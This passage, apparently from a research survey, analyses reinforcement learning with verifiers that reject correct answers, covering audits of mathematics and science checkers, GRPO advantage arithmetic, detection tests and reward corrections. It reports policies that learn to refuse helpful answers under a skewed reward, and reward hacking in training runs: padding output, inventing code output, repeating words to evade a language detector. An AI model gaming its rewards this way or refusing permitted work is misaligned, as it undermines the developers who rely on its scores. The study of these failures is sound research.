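A deduction can also do harm if it applies to every helpful answer but not to refusals. Suppose three helpful chemistry answers score −5.0, −4.6 and −5.4, and a refusal scores −1.0. GRPO gives the helpful answers advantages of −0.57, −0.34 and −0.80, and the refusal +1.71. The policy learns to refuse, even if the reward model ranks the helpful answers correctly among themselves. A verifier that rejects every answer wouldn't cause this, because it gives helpful answers and refusals the same score of 0.

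As refusals become more common, fewer groups contain a helpful answer to compare them with. Once the policy always refuses, the rewards contain no information about which helpful answers are better. Correcting the reward model then might not be enough, because the policy may no longer sample any helpful answers.

Mire and colleagues found one case where a reward model, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, wrongly scored a refusal above a supportive answer. The question was where to have a sick dog put down, and the supportive answer scored higher in standard English but the refusal scored higher in African American English. Some of their other examples went the opposite way. When the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, another reward model correctly scored a refusal higher in standard English but scored an answer that gave the PIN higher in African American English. These examples don't show that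 refusals outscore helpful answers across a whole domain.

Fixed penalties can create the same problem. Suppose the training software gives −1 to any answer that reaches the length limit before it is finished, and uses the reward model's score for all other answers. This discourages unfinished answers in mathematics, where finished answers score around 2, but rewards them in chemistry, where finished answers score around −5.

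## How much of a domain real checkers reject, and how this is found out

Researchers audit a checker by collecting answers, using a more reliable method to decide which are correct, and counting how many of the correct ones the checker rejects. Published audits have found checkers that reject most of the correct answers in some subjects, and all of them for some forms of answer. None appears to have found a checker that rejects every correct answer in a subject.

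### Mathematics

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) audited three widely used rule-based checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected 8,000 answers from language models. GPT-4o labelled each answer right or wrong, and its labels closely matched human ones on a sample of 1,000.

When the checkers accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time. Their weakness was *recall*, the share of correct answers they accept (1 minus the false-negative rate). Gupta and Joshi report an average recall of 86% to 93%, so the checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers. On Skywork-OR1, a harder collection, recall fell to 78%. Rules of this kind have trouble matching, for example, an answer of "3 hours" to a key of "180 minutes".

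*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger audit of Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker, on Big-Math, a collection of more than 250,000 problems. A 7-billion-parameter model answered each problem four times, and 226,000 of its answers contained a boxed result but failed the check. Two language models then judged these rejected answers, and an answer counted as a false negative only when both called it correct. By this count, 87,000 of the rejected answers (38.5%) were correct. A manual check of 200 of them found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not the share of all correct answers that the checker rejected.

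The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, although the abstract of *TinyV* describes it as a share of all responses. The false-negative rate is much lower. There were about a million answers, four for each of 250,000 problems. If nearly all of them had a boxed result, the checker accepted about 774,000. Assuming those were correct, it rejected 87,000 of 861,000 correct answers, or about 10%, which is in line with the rates Huang and colleagues found.

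The share of rejections that were mistakes varied by source, and in CN_K12, one of the sources in Big-Math, it was more than half. Across the collection, the most common cause of these mistakes was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval where the key has an inequality. Of the 95,000 questions with at least one rejected answer, 40,000 had a correct answer rejected. Some of those 40,000 also had correct answers that passed, so the policy could still learn from them.

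Xu and colleagues also measured how often the checker rejected every correct answer to a question. They trained two Qwen models with GRPO on 5,000 hard questions, with eight rollouts per question, and had language models recheck the rollouts. Early in training, 50% of the questions had no accepted rollout, but only 35% had no correct one. So for about three in ten of the questions with no accepted rollout, the policy had produced a correct answer that the checker rejected. The rollouts for these questions contributed as little to the update as rollouts from a rejected domain would. Unlike in a rejected domain, though, a later rollout for the same question could still pass if it used a notation the checker recognized.

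### Other subjects

Rule-based checkers do much worse outside mathematics. Huang and colleagues found that they accepted fewer than 60% of correct answers on WebInstruct-Verified, a collection of general science questions. Hugging Face's checker accepted only 47%. Gupta and Joshi give the full range as 35% to 58%, so the worst of these checkers rejected about two-thirds of correct answers.

*General-Reasoner* (2025) reports an even higher rate. A checker built on the same Hugging Face software rejected 77.8% of a sample of 50,000 answers that the language model Gemini-2.0-Flash had judged correct. The true rate of wrongful rejection may be lower, because Gemini may have accepted some wrong answers, and the checker's rejections of those are counted as errors.

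The same audit suggests that rejection rates differ between subjects because the answers take different forms. The checker did worst on lists and free text. A verifier trained for the task, which accepted 78.7% of the same answers overall, had its largest advantage in subjects such as physics and engineering, where answers take many forms, and a smaller one in economics, where more of the questions are multiple-choice. If nearly all the answers in a subject take a form that the checker can't handle, it will reject nearly all of them.

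Language models used as verifiers have different weaknesses. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected university-level and competition questions in four sciences, and human experts labelled the answers that the reasoning model QwQ-32B gave. The table shows the share of correct answers that each of four verifiers rejected when given the full response and allowed to write a long assessment. xVerify-8B-I is trained to verify answers, and the others are general-purpose models.

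| Verifier | Mathematics | Chemistry | Biology | Physics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B-I | 44.2% | 3.5% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19.9% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 28.7% | 3.5% | 51.8% | 2.6% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.5% | 6.4% | 70.5% | 13.4% | 24.1% |

A low overall rejection rate can hide a much higher one in a single domain. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for example, rejected 11.6% of correct answers overall but more than half of those in biology. The percentages imply that only 112 of the biology answers were correct, so biology had little effect on the overall rate.

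The share of correct answers a checker rejects can also depend heavily on its settings. When Li and colleagues limited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to eight tokens of output, it rejected 17% of the correct biology answers instead of 70.5%. Individual figures need some caution, though, because the recall figures for two of the xVerify models seem to be swapped in one of the published tables.

Training a model specifically to verify answers doesn't reliably fix the problem. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tested 13 model-based verifiers on 168 cases. Those trained for the task gave the right verdict less than 90% of the time, mainly because they rejected correct answers. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, gave the right verdict 92.26% of the time.

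### Total rejection of answer forms and single tasks

Xin's audit of four mathematics checkers found rejection rates of 100%, but for forms of answer rather than subjects. One checker, which tidies up the text of an answer and compares it with the key, rejected all 634 rewritten answers in set notation and all 2,062 unreduced fractions, such as 12/36 for 1/3. Another rejected all the unreduced fractions and 97.5% of the answers in set notation.

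Neither checker claims to handle those forms, and the errors are pattern-specific, since a policy that reduced its fractions could still earn a reward.

Some single tasks may come closer to the strict definition. According to Gupta and Joshi, Rajan (2026) examined tests that language models had written to repair programming tasks whose original tests accepted wrong code. The new tests were defective 61.9% of the time, rejecting the reference patch, a code change known to solve the task. These defective tests reject at least one correct solution, but another correct patch might pass.

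In formal mathematics, a theorem translated into Lean with a condition left out may be false. If it is, Lean will reject every proof of it, so the policy can't earn a reward even if it can prove the original theorem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five Lean benchmarks by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), which reported 4,833 findings. These included trivially true statements as well as unprovable ones, so the total is not a count of tasks on which Lean rejects every proof.

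A checker would reject a whole domain if the same fault affected every task in it. That could happen if one faulty program produced all the tests for a programming language, or all the Lean translations for a branch of mathematics.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that such faults are rare. Audits usually test well-known checkers on public collections of problems, while a domain-wide error might come from a mistake in one developer's settings. The collections may also be unrepresentative. Xu and colleagues point out that developers often leave out problems that are hard to verify with rule-based checkers, and an audit would find the highest rejection rates on those problems.

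### A pass rate of zero has two explanations

When a checker rejects every chemistry answer, the questions may be too hard for the policy or the checker may be wrong. If $a$ is the policy's true accuracy, the expected pass rate is

$$\text{pass rate} = a\,(1 - \text{FNR}) + (1 - a)\,\text{FPR}.$$

If the checker accepts no wrong answers, the second term is 0, and the pass rate is 0 either when $a$ is 0 or when the false-negative rate is 100%. Low pass rates are ambiguous in the same way. A pass rate of 2.5% could mean that the policy solves one question in 40, or that it solves half and the checker rejects 95% of its correct answers.

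Aphale and Liu's pass-rate filter drops a question if none of 16 sampled answers passes, so it would drop every question in a domain where the checker rejects all answers. If 2.5% of answers passed, it would still drop about two-thirds of the questions, even if the policy could solve half of them.

Dropping these questions makes the fault harder to find, because the training log no longer contains any chemistry, the average reward goes up, and an audit of the remaining questions may show a low false-negative rate. Some questions that such filters remove are hard to check as well as hard to solve. Xu and colleagues built a benchmark of 250 questions with hard-to-verify answers, and took half of them from Big-Math problems on which Llama-3.1-8B had a pass rate below 5%.

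A developer can get a first warning by recording how many questions the filter removes from each domain. If chemistry includes both school exercises and research problems, the policy should solve some of the easier ones, so a pass rate of exactly zero is suspicious. The developer can also run a stronger model on the same questions. It should pass some of them if they are merely too hard for the policy, but none if the checker rejects the whole domain.

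With some verifiers, the two explanations overlap because the verifier rejects more correct answers when the question is hard. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied language models that judge answers without a reference answer. They measured each problem's difficulty by how often 15 models solved it in 64 attempts each, and divided the problems into four equal groups. As problems got harder, the judges recognized fewer of the correct answers, while their ability to spot wrong answers showed no clear trend. This held in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in natural language.

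One of these judges, the verifier from Gupta and Joshi's survey, rejected about half of the correct answers to the hardest questions and almost none of those to the easiest. Zhou and colleagues examined whether judges that rejected correct answers had solved the problems incorrectly themselves, which could explain this pattern. Such a judge makes a hard domain look harder than it is, and it may fail to recognize correct answers to questions that the policy has only just learned to solve.

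### What the training record can't reveal

Better logging wouldn't resolve the ambiguity. Moya and colleagues prove a related result for a verifier that accepts wrong answers. They define a training record that contains every question, answer and verdict, as well as the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

The proof compares two situations, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some accepted answers are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, and training depends only on the verdicts. If both runs use the same random choices, they start with the same policy, sample the same answers, make the same updates, and so produce identical records. An alarm based only on the record would go off equally often in both situations, so it either raises a false alarm in the first or misses the errors in the second.

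Knowing that the verifier makes mistakes doesn't help to find them. Moya and colleagues show that no method using only the record can guarantee a correct label for any accepted answer. For each such answer, there is a situation consistent with the record in which the method is wrong at least half the time.

These theorems cover only wrong acceptances. Moya and colleagues assume that every rejected answer is wrong, so the situations they compare never differ on a rejected answer. In an appendix, they consider a verifier that also rejects correct answers and conclude that wrong acceptances remain just as hard to detect, but they don't prove a theorem about detecting wrong rejections.

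But their argument also applies to a domain where the checker rejects every answer. The rewards there are the same whatever the policy's true accuracy, so the updates and the records are the same too. Analyzing the records alone therefore can't show whether chemistry, for example, is too hard for the policy or the checker is broken.

An equation in the same appendix shows how much is hidden. Allowing for wrong rejections, true accuracy is

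$$p_G = p - p_H + P(\text{correct and rejected}),$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $p_H$ is the share that it wrongly accepts. In a rejected domain, $p$ and $p_H$ are both 0. The policy's true accuracy is then equal to the last term, which training never observes.

Extra information about correctness can reveal a checker's errors. Moya and colleagues use audits that reveal the true label of some answers, but they audit only accepted answers because they want to reduce wrong acceptances. If a checker rejected every answer in a domain, none of those answers would be audited. A developer looking for wrong rejections has to audit rejected answers or test the checker on correct answers from another source.

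### Tests that separate a broken checker from a hard domain

The easiest test is to submit a reference solution and see whether the checker accepts it. A rejection means that the checker, the reference or the software connecting them is faulty, however hard the question is. The developer should put the reference in the format that the prompt asks for and run it through the same software as a real rollout, because otherwise the test could miss a fault in the step that extracts the answer, such as a failure to remove the box around it.

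Passing this test proves much less than failing it, because a checker that compares text character by character will accept its own key and may still reject everything the policy writes. Xin's rewritten reference answers provide a stricter test. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites within their claimed scope. Even this test won't expose a wrong key, since the checker will accept the wrong answer and equivalent rewrites of it. It also requires a reference, which an unprovable Lean statement can't have.

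A developer can also send a sample of rejected answers to a second checker or a human expert. The developer should sample each domain separately, because if chemistry accounts for 1% of all rejections, a general sample of 200 will contain only about two chemistry answers. When a checker rejects every answer in a domain, the share of those rejections that are mistaken equals the policy's accuracy in that domain. At an accuracy of 20%, a sample of 30 has a 99.9% chance of containing at least one correct answer, but at 1%, the developer needs a sample of about 300 for a 95% chance.

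The second checker's errors can make the results hard to interpret. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on the MATH-500 benchmark. If chemistry were so hard that the policy got every question wrong, this verifier would wrongly overturn about 34 of every 100 rejections. If the policy were solving 20% of the questions and the first checker rejected everything, it would overturn about 44. A small sample could not reliably distinguish these two cases.

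Requiring two judges to agree, as the *TinyV* audit did, reduces such false alarms, but by less than if the judges erred independently. Language models tend to make the same mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes. Two judges can also reject the same correct answers. The manual check in the *TinyV* audit wouldn't have caught this, because Xu and colleagues drew its 200 answers from those that both judges had accepted. If both checkers use the same wrong answer key, the second will probably confirm the first one's error.

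Agreement among rejected answers can suggest a false negative, even without a second checker. If seven of eight rollouts for a question give 79.637 and the checker rejects all seven, the checker or the answer key may be wrong. A calculation can go wrong in many ways, so separate attempts that reach the same result are often right. Unlike the reference test, this method can expose a wrong key.

However, policies also repeat wrong answers, especially on hard questions. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the most common answer was wrong for 25.85% of the questions in MATH-500 and 73.33% of those in AIME 2024. Agreement among answers is therefore better for choosing which questions a person should review than for deciding that the checker is wrong. It also works poorly when answers are hard to compare. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, and counting 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer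 requires an equivalence check, which may be the faulty part of the checker.

The most informative test measures the false-negative rate separately for each domain, using the policy's own answers. It requires labelling a sample of both accepted and rejected answers, because the rate is the share of all correct answers that the checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates at the start and end of training and breaking results down by category. They also recommend reporting how often the verifier fails to return a valid verdict, which would reveal a checker that crashes on every answer of one kind.

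The measurement needs repeating because the policy's answers change as it learns. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers rejected correct answers from stronger models more often. The evidence from within training is less clear. In Xu and colleagues' runs, the share of questions with at least one false negative so far rose to 46.7% for one model and 50.5% for the other. This share is cumulative and can't fall, so its rise doesn't show that the checker was getting worse.

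The result also depends on how the developer divides the questions. A checker that rejects every program in one language may look only slightly unreliable if all programming tasks count as a single domain. Finer categories help, but each contains fewer correct answers. If the checker rejects all of 10 correct answers, its true acceptance rate could still be as high as 26%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. If it rejects all of 112, the limit is 2.6%.

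If the sample contains no correct answers, the false-negative rate is undefined because it would be zero divided by zero. This can happen in a domain that is very hard for the policy, whether or not the checker works. To measure the rate, the developer then needs correct answers from a stronger model or a human expert, written as the policy would write them.

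## What happens to performance in a rejected domain

If a checker rejects every chemistry answer throughout a run, the model's true accuracy in chemistry could stay the same, rise or fall. Egashira and colleagues predict that training on such a domain "can do no more than plateau", but they didn't test this. Each of their runs used only one kind of question, so none could show how rewards from other domains affect a domain that gets none.

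Gupta and Joshi present the prediction more like a finding. They write in their survey that false negatives spanning a domain produce a plateau, and they list this next to effects that other studies measured. Their only source for this claim is the sentence by Egashira and colleagues, so the survey adds no new evidence.

The two papers also define a plateau differently. Egashira and colleagues use the term when true performance rises during training but levels off below the result of clean training. Gupta and Joshi use it when true performance stalls while the verifier's reward rises. Neither definition quite fits a strictly rejected domain, because the verifier's reward there is always 0, so it can't rise, and the domain's own rewards can't cause an initial rise in true performance.

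Suppose the policy starts at 20% accuracy in chemistry and would reach 90% with a working checker. The zero-gradient argument correctly implies that the rejected chemistry questions contribute nothing to learning, so accuracy should stay at 20% if the run has no other domains or rewards. If accuracy rises to 50%, the gain came from something else, such as mathematics questions in the same run or a reward for format. Training on mathematics could in principle even raise chemistry accuracy to 90%, so the argument doesn't set a ceiling on chemistry performance.

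A developer who sees a plateau may not suspect that the checker is rejecting correct answers, because a rejected domain would look like a set of impossible questions. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, attributes most plateaus to one of three causes: questions that were too easy, questions the model had almost no chance of solving in the number of rollouts it was allowed, or faults in the verifier or data that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning.

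### Training with no signal at all

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports the closest published run to training only on a rejected domain. The experimenters sampled 512 answers per question from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They kept 190 questions whose sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect, called this set Zero-Variance MATH, and trained the model on it with GRPO.

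As expected, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update. The experimenters conclude that such questions do little to improve the policy and mainly hold it near the reference model.

The never-solved questions produced the same rewards as a rejected domain would, and the always-solved ones also produced advantages of 0. The result therefore supports the prediction that performance stays flat, but only weakly, because the algebra almost guarantees this result.

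The run also differs in two ways from training with a rejected domain in practice. It included no other questions that could change the model's parameters. The model also had no accuracy to lose on the questions it never solved, whereas a policy that starts at 20% accuracy in chemistry can get worse.

### Answer keys that almost never match

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested something close to total rejection. They replaced the answer keys of mathematics problems with random whole numbers, for example between 1 and 1,000, so a correct answer earned a reward only if it happened to match the key. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using 64 questions per step, 16 rollouts per question and no KL penalty, then tested it on MATH-500 and on AIME and AMC competition problems.

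They compared the random keys with three other ways of giving rewards:

| What earned a reward | Result |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | Highest accuracy |
| Any answer in a box | Levelled off quickly, below clean training |
| A wrong answer that the model itself had given earlier | 8.5 to 10.0 points below clean training |
| A random whole number | 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model |

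With random keys, accuracy fell well below its starting level. Pilot runs had collapsed by the end of the second pass through the data, so Zhu and Kang stopped this experiment after two passes, while the others ran for three.

Rare rewards for chance matches may explain the collapse. A whole-number answer between 1 and 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching a random key in that range, whether it is right or wrong. With 1,024 rollouts per step, the run would give at most about one reward per step on average. If one answer in a group of 16 matches, it gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26, including any correct ones. When the correct answer is a fraction or a formula, it can never match, so only wrong answers can earn a reward. A quick guess is as likely to match as a careful solution, so the rewards do not favor careful reasoning.

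Other parts of the set-up may have made this worse. There was no KL penalty to pull the policy back toward its starting point. If the optimizer was Adam, as is common, it would also have enlarged the rare updates, because it divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. In a mixed run, gradients from mathematics problems with sound rewards would set that typical size, so an occasional stray reward in chemistry would have less effect.

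A domain where the checker rejects every answer produces no rewards, so it can't cause a collapse in this way. The experiment is more informative about domains where the checker rejects nearly all correct answers and sometimes accepts a wrong one.

### A false signal in place of a missing one

The policy received many more rewards in the runs that used the model's own wrong answers as keys. Zhu and Kang started with an existing set of supposedly wrong keys, but found that 16.4% were unusable, mostly because they were correct. They removed these with the help of GPT-5 Pro and a second language-model check, which left 12,769 problems.

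During training, the average reward was 149% higher than with correct keys, because the model already tended to give the answers that the keys now rewarded. The model also became more certain of its answers and wrote shorter responses, averaging 932 tokens on AIME problems, compared with 1,343 after clean training.

With one attempt per problem, this model did slightly better than the untrained one. When both could make several attempts, it scored up to 6.1 points lower. A false signal can therefore raise single-attempt accuracy, the usual measure, while reducing the number of problems a model can solve at all. This false signal also did less damage than the random keys, perhaps because the model's own wrong answers usually come from real attempts at the problem, so training still rewarded attempting a solution.

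According to Zhu and Kang, earlier work with the uncleaned keys reported accuracy on MATH-500 within 5 points of clean training. After the correct keys were removed, the gap was 9 points. If the correct keys explain the difference, a checker can preserve much of the benefit of training even if it accepts only a modest share of correct answers.

The run that rewarded any boxed answer shows what could happen in a rejected domain when the developer also rewards format. The checker rejects even correct answers in such a domain, so the policy is rewarded only for format. In this run, accuracy appeared to rise slightly before it quickly levelled off and stayed steady, and it was at least as high as with the wrong keys. A likely reason for the gain is that some of the untrained model's correct answers didn't follow the required format.

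### The dispute over random rewards

Random rewards can also raise scores. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model Zhu and Kang used, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and even the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Some argue that clipping favours answers the model already tends to give, and that this model tends to reason in the style of computer code, which works well on MATH-500. Others suspect that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.60% of them, compared with 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B. A third group argues that clipping has too little effect to matter and that the gains depend on how strong the model is, since some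 models outside the Qwen family also gain.

A strictly rejected domain still cannot improve from its own rewards. They are all equal, so they produce no update for clipping to distort, whereas random rewards usually differ within a group and so produce advantages that move the policy.

The dispute affects how to interpret a gain in a rejected domain. If a Qwen model's chemistry improves while the checker rejects every chemistry answer, updates from mathematics problems may have brought out habits the model already had. A developer would need to repeat the run with another family of models, and with questions written after the model's release, before concluding that the model had learned any chemistry from the mathematics problems.

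It is also unclear why random rewards helped this model while random keys harmed it. Part of the reason may be that random keys match so rarely. Clipping may also matter. It takes effect only once the policy has moved away from the version that produced the rollouts, and Zhu and Kang made a single update per batch, so it would have had almost no effect in their runs. If clipping causes the gains from random rewards, those runs were unlikely to show them.

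### Gains and losses from other domains

Xu and colleagues report a comparison that bears on whether training on questions with sound rewards transfers to questions without them. They used a rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, to train two Qwen models on 5,000 questions from DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems whose answers are easy to check. They separately trained the same models with the same checker on 5,000 Big-Math questions on which it was known to reject correct answers. The table gives the results on *HardVerify-Math*, their benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to check, and on three standard benchmarks.

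| Model and benchmark | Trained on easy-to-check questions | Trained on hard-to-check questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HardVerify-Math | 53.01% | 58.64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 72.60% | 72.40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AMC | 38.55% | 44.58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Olympiad | 32.54% | 31.65% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HardVerify-Math | 55.82% | 62.65% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 78.00% | 79.80% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC | 56.63% | 48.19% |
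| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Olympiad | 36.11% | 38.04% |

The models trained on easy-to-check questions received few or no rewards for answers like those in HardVerify-Math, so they had to rely on transfer, as a policy would in a rejected domain. They scored 5.6 and 6.8 points lower on HardVerify-Math than the models trained on hard-to-check questions. Neither training set had a consistent advantage on the standard benchmarks. Xu and colleagues conclude that training on questions with simple answers leaves a model underprepared for answers in more complex forms.

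This suggests that training on a domain with a faulty checker can be better than leaving the domain out, as long as the checker accepts some correct answers. The comparison doesn't include the models' scores before training, so it doesn't show how much they gained from transfer. A score of 53.01% could be a large improvement or none.

Other differences between the runs could also explain the gap. Half of the 250 questions in HardVerify-Math come from Big-Math, as do all the hard-to-check training questions, so the models given those questions were trained on material more similar to the test. Xu and colleagues also chose the Big-Math questions for their difficulty but drew the DeepScaleR questions at random. The gap for Qwen2.5-7B is only about 14 questions, though the second model's gap is in the same direction.

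Both training sets were mathematics, so the comparison tests transfer between forms of answer within one subject. Transfer to a different subject can be harmful. Gupta and Joshi cite a result from Cai and colleagues in which Llama-3.2-3B was trained with noisy, uncorrected rewards. Its score fell from 73.9 to 43.9 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that were outside the training task and supplied no reward.

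We can't infer from that result what sound rewards in the other domains would do. The puzzle experiments by Ramesh and colleagues used working checkers, and accuracy on earlier puzzles still fell when training moved on to new ones. So sound rewards elsewhere don't guarantee that a neglected domain keeps its starting accuracy. However, neither experiment kept the neglected domain's questions in the batch with rewards of 0. Keeping them there could limit the drop in accuracy if the run has a KL penalty.

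Harm can also spread from a domain where rewards are extremely rare to the rest of the model's abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* includes training runs that each used a single question. One question was a geometry problem that the model rarely got right, and one of the rewarded responses contained only the boxed answer, 40. The policy learned to skip the reasoning. Over 58 steps, its average response shrank from 510.7 tokens to 45.7. Its accuracy fell from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500 and from 39.8% to 25.3% on AMC.

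The accepted answer was correct, so this was not a checker error in the usual sense. But the same thing could happen in a domain where the checker rejects nearly every correct answer and the few it accepts share a flaw. For example, a checker that can read only bare numbers might reward only answers that show no working, whereas one that rejected every answer would at least leave the model's reasoning unchanged.

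### When only wrong answers earn a reward

The strict definition also excludes false positives, because the verifier accepts nothing. Real checkers may be less consistent. Suppose that a chemistry checker rejects every correct answer but accepts a small share of wrong ones. Its false-negative rate is 1, so

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - 1 = -\text{FPR}.$$

Any false positives therefore make J negative, and Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that wrong answers will displace correct ones. For a policy with 20% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 1%, their equation predicts that accuracy will fall at about 4% of the speed at which it would rise in clean training. The equation overestimates the speed when rewards are this rare, so the decline might be too slow to notice in a short run. But if the policy can learn what triggers the false positives, their rate rises and the decline speeds up. Accuracy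 can then fall below its starting level, which Egashira and colleagues call a collapse.

Many checkers accept some wrong answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two coding benchmarks in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. These errors are repeatable, unlike random noise, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time.

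Policies don't always learn to exploit these errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, training on leaky tests raised the training reward but left accuracy on held-out problems unchanged, and the amount of reward going to wrong programs didn't grow over 800 steps. But those tests also accepted correct programs, so the policy could earn rewards by solving the task, which it can't do in a domain where correct answers never pass.

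Even a checker that accepts every correct answer can make a policy worse. Moya and colleagues derive the conditions under which the verifier's reward rises while correctness falls. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this with an overly lenient checker. The policy learned to pad its output, and the score from the checker reached 0.940 while an exact measure of faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667 on 96 held-out episodes.

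The harm from a false positive depends partly on what the policy has to write to get it. In one set of runs, Egashira and colleagues rewarded every correct answer and every answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly put it in front of ordinary arithmetic, and accuracy reached 64.3% for Qwen and 54.3% for OLMo. When it was "python", they wrote code, invented its output and gave an arbitrary number as the answer, and accuracy fell to 0.6% and 2.0% respectively.

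To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a pattern $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the pattern, and $A^*$ is the advantage each answer would get from the ground-truth verifier. A positive value means that answers with the pattern tend to be better than the rest of their group. When a pattern was common at the start of training, a positive value usually led to a plateau and a negative value to a collapse. The same distinction would probably matter if a false positive of this kind were the only source of reward in chemistry. A pattern that usually accompanies sound reasoning could raise accuracy for a while, until every answer contained it and the rewards became equal.

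Egashira and colleagues also ran experiments that combined false negatives with false positives. In the most relevant experiment, the checker rejected every answer it classified as English and accepted any other answer that was correct or contained "Certainly". At the start of training, almost no correct answer earned a reward, as happens in a domain that the checker rejects in practice.

Qwen switched to Chinese, which made it unlikely to write "Certainly", so it learned the arithmetic after a delay. OLMo's accuracy rose to 54.3% and plateaued when "Certainly" was the checker's only fault, but adding the false negatives made it collapse completely. This is probably because OLMo got past the language detector by padding its answers with repeated English words. "Certainly" could easily be one of them, and once it was, the reward no longer depended on whether the sum was correct.

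That experiment didn't test a wholly rejected domain, because correct answers could still earn rewards if they weren't classified as English. Other evidence also suggests that a shortage of legitimate rewards encourages *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns rewards without doing the intended task. Gupta and Joshi report that hacking can fade and then return during training, most readily when legitimate rewards are scarce.

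## Which remedies restore a signal

Suppose again that a checker rejects every chemistry answer, although 20% of the policy's chemistry answers are correct. Because correct and incorrect answers get the same verdict, a method that relies only on the checker's verdicts can't teach the policy which answers are correct. A remedy needs another source of information about correctness to do that.

Most published remedies target other errors. Gupta and Joshi found that most had been tested against only one kind of error, and none of the experiments described below used a checker that rejects a whole domain. We therefore have to infer from each method's design what it would do with such a checker.

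### More sampling, hints and larger weights

Longer training, larger groups and a higher temperature, which makes sampling more random, only produce more or different chemistry answers for the checker to reject. Hints fail for the same reason. If the prompt includes the first steps of a solution, the policy might solve 60% of the questions instead of 20%, but the checker would still reject every correct answer. Giving chemistry more weight in the update doesn't help either, because the advantages are 0 and stay 0 at any weight.

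These methods are more useful when the checker rejects a domain only in practice. If it accepts answers in one unusual format, more varied sampling might find that format, and a prompt that describes the format could solve the problem immediately. The prompt can work without adding any information about chemistry because the checker already distinguishes right answers from wrong ones in that format.

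RL-ZVP uses the policy's uncertainty about each token to create a signal for all-zero groups, without new information about correctness. *Distill Where You Fail* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ordinary GRPO on three models. RL-ZVP's average score on mathematics was 0.2 to 2.4 points lower for all three. Its average score on programming was clearly higher for two and almost the same for the third. A rejected domain would be a harder test, because many of the answers in its all-zero groups could be correct.

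### Corrections for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a checker errs, it is possible to adjust the rewards so that they are right on average. The *backward correction* of Cai and colleagues replaces each reward $r$ with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}} = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}.$$

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, J is 0.7. An accepted answer earns a reward of 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29, and a rejected one earns −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.14. Correct answers pass 80% of the time, so their average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1. A similar calculation gives wrong answers an average of 0, so both averages match the rewards a perfect checker would give.

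In a rejected domain, the reward, the false-positive rate and J are all 0, so the formula gives 0/0. Cai and colleagues exclude this case by assuming the two error rates sum to less than 1. Their software also replaces a very small denominator with a small positive constant to prevent division by zero. Every chemistry answer would then get 0 divided by that constant, which is 0.

A developer who didn't know about the chemistry fault might use the run's overall error rates instead. With the rates above, every chemistry answer would get a corrected reward of −0.14. By default, the method subtracts the average corrected reward of the other answers in the group, which is also −0.14, so the result is again 0.

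The formula works for a checker that accepts only a few correct answers, but the resulting rewards are very noisy. If the checker accepts 1% of correct chemistry answers and no wrong ones, J is 0.01 and each accepted answer gets a reward of 100. For a policy with 20% accuracy, the average reward is correct at 0.2, but its standard deviation is about 4.5, compared with 0.4 for a perfect checker.

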